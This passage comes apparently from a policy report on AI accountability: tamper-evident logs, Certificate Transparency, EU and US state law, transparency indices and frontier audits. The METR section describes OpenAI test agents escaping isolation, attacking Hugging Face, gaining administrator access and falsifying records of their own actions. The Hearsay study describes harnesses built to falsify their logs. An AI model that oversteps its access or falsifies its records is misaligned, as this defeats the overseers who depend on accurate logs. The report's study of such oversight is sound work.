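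Anyone who controls the whole log can get round this by recomputing every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards, which takes a computer seconds and leaves a valid chain with a false entry in it. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a hash-chained log for AI agents, notes that only a copy of the latest fingerprint held elsewhere can expose such a rewrite. If the supermarket had to send its latest fingerprint to the regulator every evening, changing an earlier day's entries would produce a fingerprint that didn't match the regulator's copy. The regulator would receive 32 bytes a day and learn nothing about the applicants. It could tell which day the first altered entry came from, but not which entry it was. The supermarket could still rewrite today's entries before the evening.

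Checking one entry in a long chain is laborious because the supermarket has to supply every later entry, or at least its fingerprint. For an early entry in a log of one million, the fingerprints alone take up about 32 megabytes. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. The software fingerprints every entry, joins the fingerprints in pairs and fingerprints each pair. It repeats this until one fingerprint, the root, remains. To prove that an entry is in the log, the supermarket supplies the neighbouring fingerprint at each level, and the regulator recomputes the path up to the root.

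Each level has half as many fingerprints as the one below, so a proof for a log of *n* entries needs about log<sub>2</sub>(*n*) fingerprints. One million entries (about 2<sup>20</sup>) need 20 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the size of the log adds 32 bytes. Working systems need somewhat more. According to *Right to History* (2026), the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach needed 3-kilobyte proofs for a log of 80 million events. As with the chain, someone outside has to hold a copy of the root.

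### Omissions and false entries

These methods protect entries from later changes, but they cannot show that the entries were true or that the software logged every event. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which presents a tamper-evident logging system for agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals.

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the problem in *Hearsay*, a study of coding-agent harnesses, the software that passes messages between a model and its tools and also writes the log. They added a hash chain to one harness and made it falsify its own log as it ran, omitting a reply from the model in 14 runs and inserting an invented sentence in another 14. The hash chain verified in all 28. Another widely used harness, SWE-agent, lost material without any interference. In 19 of 28 runs it rejected a reply from the model, usually because the reply contained several tool calls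 at once, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection, leaving logs that looked complete.

Dai and colleagues altered one passage in each of 115 logs and tested whether careful readers would notice. The best AI reader noticed about half of the alterations, and a panel of human readers noticed 37 percent. It worked far better to keep a separate record, outside the harness, of what passed between the harness and the model, and compare it with the harness's own log. On one set of runs, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 clean logs. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks in the study was found to keep a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. A language model examined the frameworks, and a model from another company reached the same result.

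*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses a hypothetical case to show what an auditor can learn by checking one record against another. A firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor compares the agent's log with records from the server that issues permissions and the gateway that all outgoing mail must pass through. For one email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, but the permissions server has no approval for it. The firm's policy requires such an approval, so this one email refutes the claim. Confirming the claim would be much harder, because the auditor would need evidence that no outgoing email was missing from the gateway's records.

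Zhao's proofs assume that the second writer is accurate and outside the control of the team that runs the agent. This assumption is hard to meet inside a company, because even if the mail gateway belongs to a different department, both departments have the same chief executive. A second internal record therefore protects well against a faulty agent or a dishonest team, but less well against a dishonest company.

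### Certificate Transparency

Certificate authorities, the firms that issue website certificates, do not control the public logs of those certificates. A browser uses a certificate to check that it has reached the real site. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of fraudulent certificates. The response was Certificate Transparency, a system in which several independent organisations run public, append-only logs built on Merkle trees. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with proof that at least two logs have received it. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

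In 2015 Google discovered that Symantec, a certificate authority, had issued a certificate for google.com without permission. The EFF, a digital rights group, called it the first such discovery made through Certificate Transparency. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that a Google team found several more with the public logs "and a few minutes of work". Symantec looked again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for unregistered domain names. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

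In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a certificate-management company, used the logs to find 108 more bad certificates, according to TechTarget's *Certificate Transparency snags Symantec CA for improper certs*. The investigation that followed found that Symantec had let other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight. Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) announced that Chrome would stop accepting Symantec's old certificates in stages, and Symantec decided to sell its certificate business.

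Symantec is only one case, but it is good evidence that public logs can expose misconduct. Outsiders twice found certificates that the company had not reported, once just after it had investigated itself. This was possible because browsers reject unlogged certificates, which gives a certificate authority a reason to log everything, and because each certificate names a domain, whose owner can recognise a false one.

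AI logs usually lack both features. A rejection letter takes effect whether or not the supermarket logged it, and the supermarket cannot publish its applicants' details for everyone to inspect. Companies could copy the first feature in some cases. Zhao suggests that the mail gateway deliver an agent's email only if it finds an approval.

Public logs also help only if someone checks them. Between February 2024 and August 2025, a Croatian authority called Fina issued 12 unauthorised certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of an internet service run by Cloudflare. All 12 were in the public logs. Cloudflare runs such a log and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, yet it missed these until other people reported them in September 2025. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) explained that the company's alerts did not cover numerical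 addresses and that it had too many certificates to review by hand. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the 12 certificates.

### Post Office Horizon

The sub-postmasters who ran branches of the UK Post Office had no public log to consult. Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed false shortfalls in their branch accounts. The Post Office insisted that Horizon was accurate and held the sub-postmasters liable for the shortfalls. Courts wrongly convicted about 1,000 of them between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

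Sir Wyn Williams's public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* reported that Williams was satisfied that Post Office employees, some senior, "knew or at the least should have known" that the software could make errors. The inquiry found a real possibility that 13 people had killed themselves because of the scandal. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the remaining findings would not appear before September 2026, and that the police were waiting for them before recommending any charges.

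A hash chain would not have protected the sub-postmasters, because it would have preserved the false shortfalls and perhaps made them more convincing in court. They needed independent records to compare with Horizon's, and access to whatever the Post Office and Fujitsu knew about its faults. An employee could face the same problem if their employer relies on an AI agent's log to show that they approved a fraudulent payment.

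Cockburn (2026), in *Accountability Is A Design Property*, suggests that regulators could presume against an operator or supplier that cannot produce evidence. That would discourage organisations from losing inconvenient logs. It would not have been enough in the Horizon cases, where the Post Office had plenty of evidence, but it was wrong. The presumption would also have to cover records that the accused person cannot test.

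### Logging duties in the EU's AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and must help both the developer and the deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, provide otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers, according to *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the Act by the company BAUER GROUP.

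None of these duties applies yet. They were due to begin for hiring tools on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying them took effect six days earlier, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reported. The logging duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

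The Act specifies minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include, among other things, the times of each use and the people who verified the results. Zhao objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a given claim or who should write them. The three articles also do not require the logs to be tamper-evident. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) adds that logs of inputs, outputs and errors miss many failures of human oversight, such as when it was unclear whose job it was to check.

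Six months may also be too short. Ojewale and colleagues' fictional bank learns of its problem months after launch, and a rejected job applicant may take even longer to find out that others had the same experience.

### Standards and agent identifiers

Technical standards could fill in some of the missing detail. In late September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval.

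Agents' logs are harder to interpret because an agent often works through the account of the person it is helping. In Zhao's hypothetical firm, the mail gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account. Giving the agent its own identifier would help settle which happened. Zhao's sample log entry includes the agent's name and version, the user it acted for, the exact recipient and attachment, and the number of the permission it relied on.

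The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is working on a system for agent identities. Under its September 2026 draft, known as AIMS, a server issues each permission to the agent, and audit records must be tamper-evident. A click in the agent's own interface does not by itself count as authorisation. However, the minimum record covers only the action requested, not details such as the recipient of an email. The draft is unfinished and creates no legal duty.

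An identifier shows which agent acted, but not always who gave it the task. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that passes a task to another agent, which uses a third party's software to fetch sensitive data. If the log names only the second agent, an investigator cannot tell from it where the task came from. This is another instance of the problem of many hands, made harder because some of the parties involved are software and cannot be held accountable.

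### METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI invited two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to examine the agents' records. They published METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. California sued OpenAI over the incident in November.

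The investigators' two main sources were a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unauthorised message board, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. They could check each source against the other, much as Dai and colleagues compared two logs. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this and other checks, they estimated that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board.

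That was enough to establish the outline of what happened. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were communicating with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed more interested in learning how OpenAI's test was scored than in stealing the answers. The finding about their motive is less certain than the numbers because it relies on the agents' written reasoning, which does not always reflect what drove a model's behaviour.

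OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit for METR's investigators and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and shared a much larger set. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

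METR could not be sure that the records were accurate. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the examples METR found were small, obvious experiments, but it could not rule out subtler falsification. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had deleted or edited much. If OpenAI had stored the board's latest fingerprint every hour somewhere the agents could not reach, METR could have checked for later changes to the messages. Fingerprints would not have exposed the falsified records of agents' actions, because those were already false when they entered the transcripts.

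Many transcripts were too long for anyone to read in the time available, so METR gave most of the analysis to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The agents doing the analysis made mistakes, and one overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. METR saw no sign that they had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed if they had.

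OpenAI also decided which period the investigators could examine. That period ended on 13 July, before agents went further into OpenAI's own systems, and the investigation did not cover the company's safeguards or its plans to fix them. These limits on access restricted the findings at least as much as the quality of the logs did.

### Privacy, storage and trade secrets

A log detailed enough to reconstruct a decision contains a lot of personal information. A rejected applicant may ask the supermarket to erase theirs, but deleting an entry would break a simple hash chain. *aiAuthZ* describes a system that encrypts the content and stores it separately from the fingerprints that make up the chain. The system can destroy the content and leave the chain intact, so an auditor can still verify that a decision took place and what the outcome was. However, if the erased content was only a whole-number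 score from 0 to 100, anyone could recover it by fingerprinting all 101 possibilities and seeing which one matches. Attaching a random number to the content before fingerprinting it, and erasing that number as well, prevents this.

Merkle trees also help with privacy, since the supermarket can prove that one applicant's entry is in the log without revealing anyone else's. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts everything by default and lets the operator disclose single events. Keeping a second record duplicates personal data, so Zhao recommends that the second record hold only the fields an auditor needs.

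Making records tamper-evident takes very little storage or time. The fingerprints for a million entries fill 32 megabytes, and Nian and colleagues found that checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Storing the logged content takes far more space, since a single agent's transcript can run to millions of words. Analysing that content costs even more. In six days, METR used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free. Few regulators, and hardly any rejected applicants, could afford that.

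Companies also worry that logs will reveal trade secrets. OpenAI allowed METR to publish only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, and it removed some information about how the main model was trained and used. But METR had seen the unredacted transcripts and could tell readers that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. A company could also publish a fingerprint of the full record alongside the redacted version. The fingerprint would reveal no secrets, and if a court later demanded the original, the court could use the fingerprint to check that the company had not changed the record.

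## Transparency reports

Few people outside an AI company will read its logs, so most of what the public knows about a model comes from transparency reports. The value of these reports depends heavily on whether anyone besides the author can check them.

### The main kinds

A system card, published with a new model, describes the model's purpose, how the developer tested it and what the tests found. A safety framework is a developer's standing policy on which dangerous abilities it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for carrying out cyberattacks. According to Fortune (2026), the company said it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security.

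A risk report, such as the one Anthropic published in August 2026, assesses how dangerous a company's models currently are, including any it uses only internally. An incident report describes something that went wrong. Public registers list the algorithms that government agencies use, often with a short description of what each does.

| Kind | Who writes it | Who can check it | What the writer may withhold |
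|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The developer | Anyone can try a released model, but few can repeat the developer's safety tests | Trade secrets and security details |
| Safety framework | The developer | Outsiders can compare it with what the company is known to have done | Trade secrets and security details |
| Risk report | The developer | Reviewers whom the developer lets in | Any evidence the developer considers sensitive |
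| Incident report | Usually the developer | The agency that receives it | Often the whole report, as far as the public is concerned |
| Government register | The agency that uses the algorithm | Public auditors with access to the agency | Often details of policing and security |

### What California and New York require

Two American states have made some of these documents compulsory for frontier developers. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Under the Act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large frontier developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic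 risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains all this satisfies the law.

A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from its developer's control. The definition does not cover discrimination by a hiring tool, no matter how many applicants the tool rejects.

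SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer decides how strict the framework is. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft noted that the bill did not "prescribe any particular standards" for safety plans. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on risk, has warned that many of them are quietly retreating from their safety commitments. SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework but makes it harder to do so quietly, because the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

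Developers may redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years, so a court could ask for the original some time after a disaster. But the Act doesn't give any agency a routine right to read the original, or require the developer to deposit a fingerprint of it with anyone.

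Developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the Office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. All these filings are exempt from California's public-records law. From January 2027 the Office must report on the incidents to the legislature and the governor every year, but only in anonymised and aggregated form.

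New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, describes how the governor negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law. The two states' rules on frameworks, transparency reports, redaction and five-year retention are now nearly identical. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), that period starts once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred, so developers cannot gain time by delaying a formal conclusion.

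A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and can add to the reporting rules. Large developers must also tell the office who owns 5 percent or more of the company. The office will begin its own annual reports on incidents in 2028. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final Act omits the outside audits and whistleblower protections in earlier versions.

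### SB 53 in its first year

In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking the new California law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards to keep any model that posed a "high" cybersecurity risk from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, was the first that OpenAI had placed in this category. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released it without those safeguards.

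OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this model could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous but said the safety report released with the model had clarified it. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

The Midas Project could make its accusation only because OpenAI had published both the framework and a report on the model. But nobody outside the company could determine whether the accusation was correct. OpenAI assessed the model's ability to act independently using substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability. It was also interpreting a rule it had written itself. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

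The attack on Hugging Face in July revealed a problem with incident reports. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. This is probably because of how the Act defines a critical safety incident. Three of the definition's four categories require death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of OpenAI's agents had falsified records of their own actions, so the fourth category arguably applied, but the state did not take that view. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would probably have made no difference.

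A reporting deadline also cannot start until the developer notices the incident. KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. The public then learned the details from OpenAI and the outside investigators it had invited, although SB 53 did not require either to publish them. In *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, calls the gap a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law but asked California to strengthen it after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

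In November California sued OpenAI under unfair-competition and nuisance laws much older than SB 53. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls and constant oversight of its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents. OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If they are true, even an official with subpoena power has struggled to find out what happened.

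### Punishing false statements

The main criticism of SB 53 is that it includes no systematic verification. A large developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors but does not have to hire any. The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports and receives summaries of internal risk assessments, but it has no power under the Act to inspect the evidence behind them.

Defenders of the law can reply that it makes lying punishable. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a large one may not break its own framework or mislead anyone about whether it is following it. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described this as a low floor, since a company can adopt almost any plan as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it. Still, companies now have a legal reason to keep promises that used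 to be voluntary.

As with DeAngelo's auditors, the threat of punishment works only if somebody might discover a false statement. Employees are probably the most likely to expose one. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who handle critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections could do more than transparency reports to keep companies honest, but only if an employee knows about the problem and is willing to report it.

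The ban also exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and it may not cover accurate statements that leave out something important, such as Anthropic's public claim about how much AI was speeding up its research. How California deals with such cases will matter elsewhere. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that the state's choices affect AI governance in other states and countries. New York has already copied most of the Act.

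### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers have compiled since 2023, measures how much AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power. Thirty cover the model itself, including its abilities and risks, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

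Seven companies reported on their own practices. The researchers compiled reports on the other six from public documents and used an AI agent to search for anything they had missed. Two researchers independently scored every indicator and agreed 89 percent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

The final average was just under 41 out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest in the history of the Index, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. Five of the scored companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and all five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) finished in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that major companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a very good one.

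Companies were more willing to publish good news about their models than bad news. Twelve of the 13 companies published capability tests, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results when the model came out. Only IBM released the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat its risk tests. Good results help sell a model, while disclosing a risk may help someone sue the company. No company adequately disclosed how many of its test questions were also in the training data. This overlap can make a model look more capable than it is.

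These results give little support to the idea that size makes companies open. IBM is very large, but Writer, a much smaller company, also scored far above the average. Both sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask for more documentation than consumers do. Developers seem to be less open about larger models. Those whose models are thought to have used the most computing power were the most secretive about it. IBM estimated that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million in total, a small sum for a leading developer, so IBM may have had fewer commercial secrets to protect.

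The researchers changed the test, so the fall from 58 to 41 does not only reflect changes in companies' behaviour. Of the 100 indicators in 2025, 55 were new, 36 were adapted and nine were unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of its model's abilities, such as "text generation", but now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for.

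The group of companies also changed, as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were added in 2025. Without Midjourney and xAI, the average would rise to about 46. Seven companies prepared their own reports in 2025, down from 14 in 2024. This matters because companies that prepare a report can use it to publish information for the first time.

Some of the decline looks real. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its 2024 model but did not do so in 2025. Meta and Amazon both prepared their own reports in both years and faced the same new indicators, but Meta's score fell by 29 points while Amazon's fell by only two.

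Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, reports that companies scored worse, but also explains that the researchers had set stricter standards for several indicators. Wan and colleagues published the paper in a journal in 2026, but there appears to be no 2026 edition of the Index, so it is too early to tell whether SB 53 has raised the scores. Higher scores would show only that companies were disclosing more, because the Index does not test whether their disclosures are true.

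### Registers of government algorithms

Public agencies also use algorithms to make decisions about people, such as which families a social worker should visit, and residents often have no way of knowing. Registers of these algorithms are meant to inform them. Since 2022, New York City has required its agencies to report each year on the algorithmic tools they use that materially affect the public, and the city publishes a combined list.

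This arrangement is weak because the agency decides what to report. If the agency does not recognise a piece of software as an algorithmic tool, or prefers not to mention it, the list will still look complete. A resident can check an entry but has no easy way to find a missing one. An auditor with access to the agency's contracts and computer systems can find omissions more easily by comparing what the agency bought with what it reported.

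In a 2023 audit, the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined AI at four New York City agencies, including the police and the education department, and concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing it. Agencies had to report certain uses every year, but they had no rules or guidance on how to use the technology. Residents could therefore have learned from a complete register which tools the city had, but not whether anyone had checked them for accuracy or fairness.

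Britain has had trouble getting government departments to report at all. Its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard became compulsory for central departments in 2024, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that the register still had only 33 entries in January 2025. Some departments may have had little to declare, but the committee thought the slow progress threatened public trust.

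### Does disclosure change conduct?

There is little direct evidence on whether transparency reports make AI companies behave better. Researchers have studied the question more carefully in other industries, where disclosure rules are older and inspectors have counted violations for decades.

In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), the economist Matthew Johnson studied press releases from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace-safety law in the United States. From 2009, OSHA's regional offices generally issued a press release when a workplace's penalties exceeded a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Factories fined just above and just below the cutoff are likely to be similar except for the publicity, so Johnson compared what happened afterwards at other workplaces near each group.

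When inspectors later visited workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres of the original offender, they found 73 percent fewer violations if that offender had been just above the cutoff for a press release rather than just below it. Injuries also fell. Employers on both sides of the cutoff had paid similar fines, so the difference came from the publicity. Johnson calculated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as a single press release did. His evidence suggested that other employers mainly worried about how their own workers would react if they were publicized too.

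Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead found a similar result for drinking water in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"* (2008). A 1996 law required American water suppliers to send customers an annual report on contaminants and any violations of health standards. Suppliers serving more than 10,000 people had to mail the report, while smaller ones could use cheaper methods such as a newspaper notice. Bennear and Olmstead followed 517 Massachusetts suppliers from 1990 to 2003 and compared how violations changed at larger and smaller suppliers after the reports began.

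Suppliers that had to mail their reports reduced their total violations by 30 to 44 percent, and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent. The study covers only one state, and larger suppliers might have improved for other reasons, although the comparison accounted for earlier differences between larger and smaller suppliers. The number of customers mattered here because the law used it to determine which suppliers had to mail reports. Few customers could switch suppliers, so the suppliers were probably responding more to complaints and local political pressure than to lost sales.

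In both cases the information concerned breaches of a specific legal standard. Somebody had already measured the workplace or the water against a limit, so readers did not have to judge a company's reasoning, as they do with an AI risk report. The information also reached people with a personal stake in it, who could put local pressure on the employer or supplier. Employers and water suppliers knew how to fix many of the problems, but an AI developer under public pressure may still not know how to stop its models from deceiving it.

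Who takes the measurements matters too. OSHA's inspectors found the safety violations, but water suppliers collected their own samples. In a later study with Katrina Jessoe, Bennear and Olmstead found signs that some Massachusetts suppliers had avoided violations by taking more samples than the rules required. For larger suppliers, the limit on certain bacteria depended on the percentage of samples that tested positive, so additional negative samples could lower that percentage. AI developers have far more freedom, since they usually choose the tests and run them.

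The OSHA press releases also named the offender, but California's annual report on AI incidents under SB 53 will leave out the companies' names. Their employees and customers will not be able to tell from it which company to question.

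## How outside auditors examine AI developers

In an external audit, outsiders do some of an AI developer's safety testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how audits of frontier developers could work. Auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security and judge its systems and practices against outside standards. Both tasks would require non-public information. Several of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some interest in the idea's success.

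### From scope to expiry

The auditor and the developer first agree on which models and practices the auditor will examine, and for which risks. Brundage and colleagues would cover four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and harms from people's interactions with AI, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. They leave out slower social changes, such as people losing skills they no longer practise.

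The auditor also needs criteria, which can come from the law, good industry practice or the developer's own policies. The developer's policies alone would set as low a standard as California's SB 53 does, but auditors can check more than whether the developer followed them. When METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it considered whether the report gave enough information and whether the reasoning was sound, and recommended ways to reduce the risk.

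Access determines much of what an auditor can find. With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and read its outputs, much as a customer can. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as samples of the training records. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and watch its internal calculations as it answers. Auditors may also ask for a version without safeguards, because testing a model only with its filters on does not show how dangerous it would be if somebody bypassed them. At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators still had the same access as ordinary users.

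During the audit, the auditors run their own tests and repeat some of the developer's to check that the developer ran them as described. They also do red-teaming, deliberately trying to make the system misbehave in ways a checklist might not anticipate. Interviews help them find out whether staff follow the written rules. For example, a release checklist might show that the head of safety approved a launch, but staff might tell the auditors that the approval came after managers had announced the date.

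The developer then reads a draft and can correct factual errors. This can improve the findings, but it also gives the company a chance to soften them. In its review of the February report, METR found, among other faults, that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR limited the risk of softening by writing one review of the report as it first received it and another that allowed for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It recommended the original to readers, but published both and explained the differences so that readers could see which improvements came after the criticism.

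The final report should explain what the auditor examined, what they concluded and how confident they are. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full version to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public might get a summary or a redacted version.

A financial audit usually covers a year that has already ended, but an AI developer can change its product the day after the auditor leaves. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Auditors might examine things that change slowly, such as how the company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Filters and other settings can change at any time, so software would have to monitor them continuously.

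### Four levels of assurance

The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The authors describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, its written reasoning and a few internal documents | Tests for dangerous abilities, limited red-teaming, interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
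| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to the main systems, and records of decisions, incidents and computing use | Repeating some of the developer's tests, extensive red-teaming, interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | Continuous monitoring, and review of major decisions as they happen | Several million dollars a year |
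| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access to the organisation, its models and its computing hardware | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, tests for tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. They can notice when its documents obviously conflict with its policies, but not whether staff do what the documents describe. AAL-2 auditors can find sloppy work and cherry-picked test results in the areas they sample, and they check that the model they are testing is the one the company released. But they still assume that nobody is deceiving them. AAL-3 should reveal most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. AAL-4 is meant for a company or government that is determined to cheat and has the money to do it well. Brundage and colleagues think it might be necessary for checking an agreement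 on AI between the United States and China.

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. One obstacle is that auditors at these levels have to account for how a company uses its computing power, since any large unexplained part could hide the training of a secret model. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. Auditors would also need secure facilities where the company cannot watch their tests and they cannot take its secrets. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

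Some obstacles are organisational. AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors who can commit to years of work and are not paid by the developer. A January 2026 paper tentatively estimated that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, provided that large investments began soon.

### Auditing the whole company

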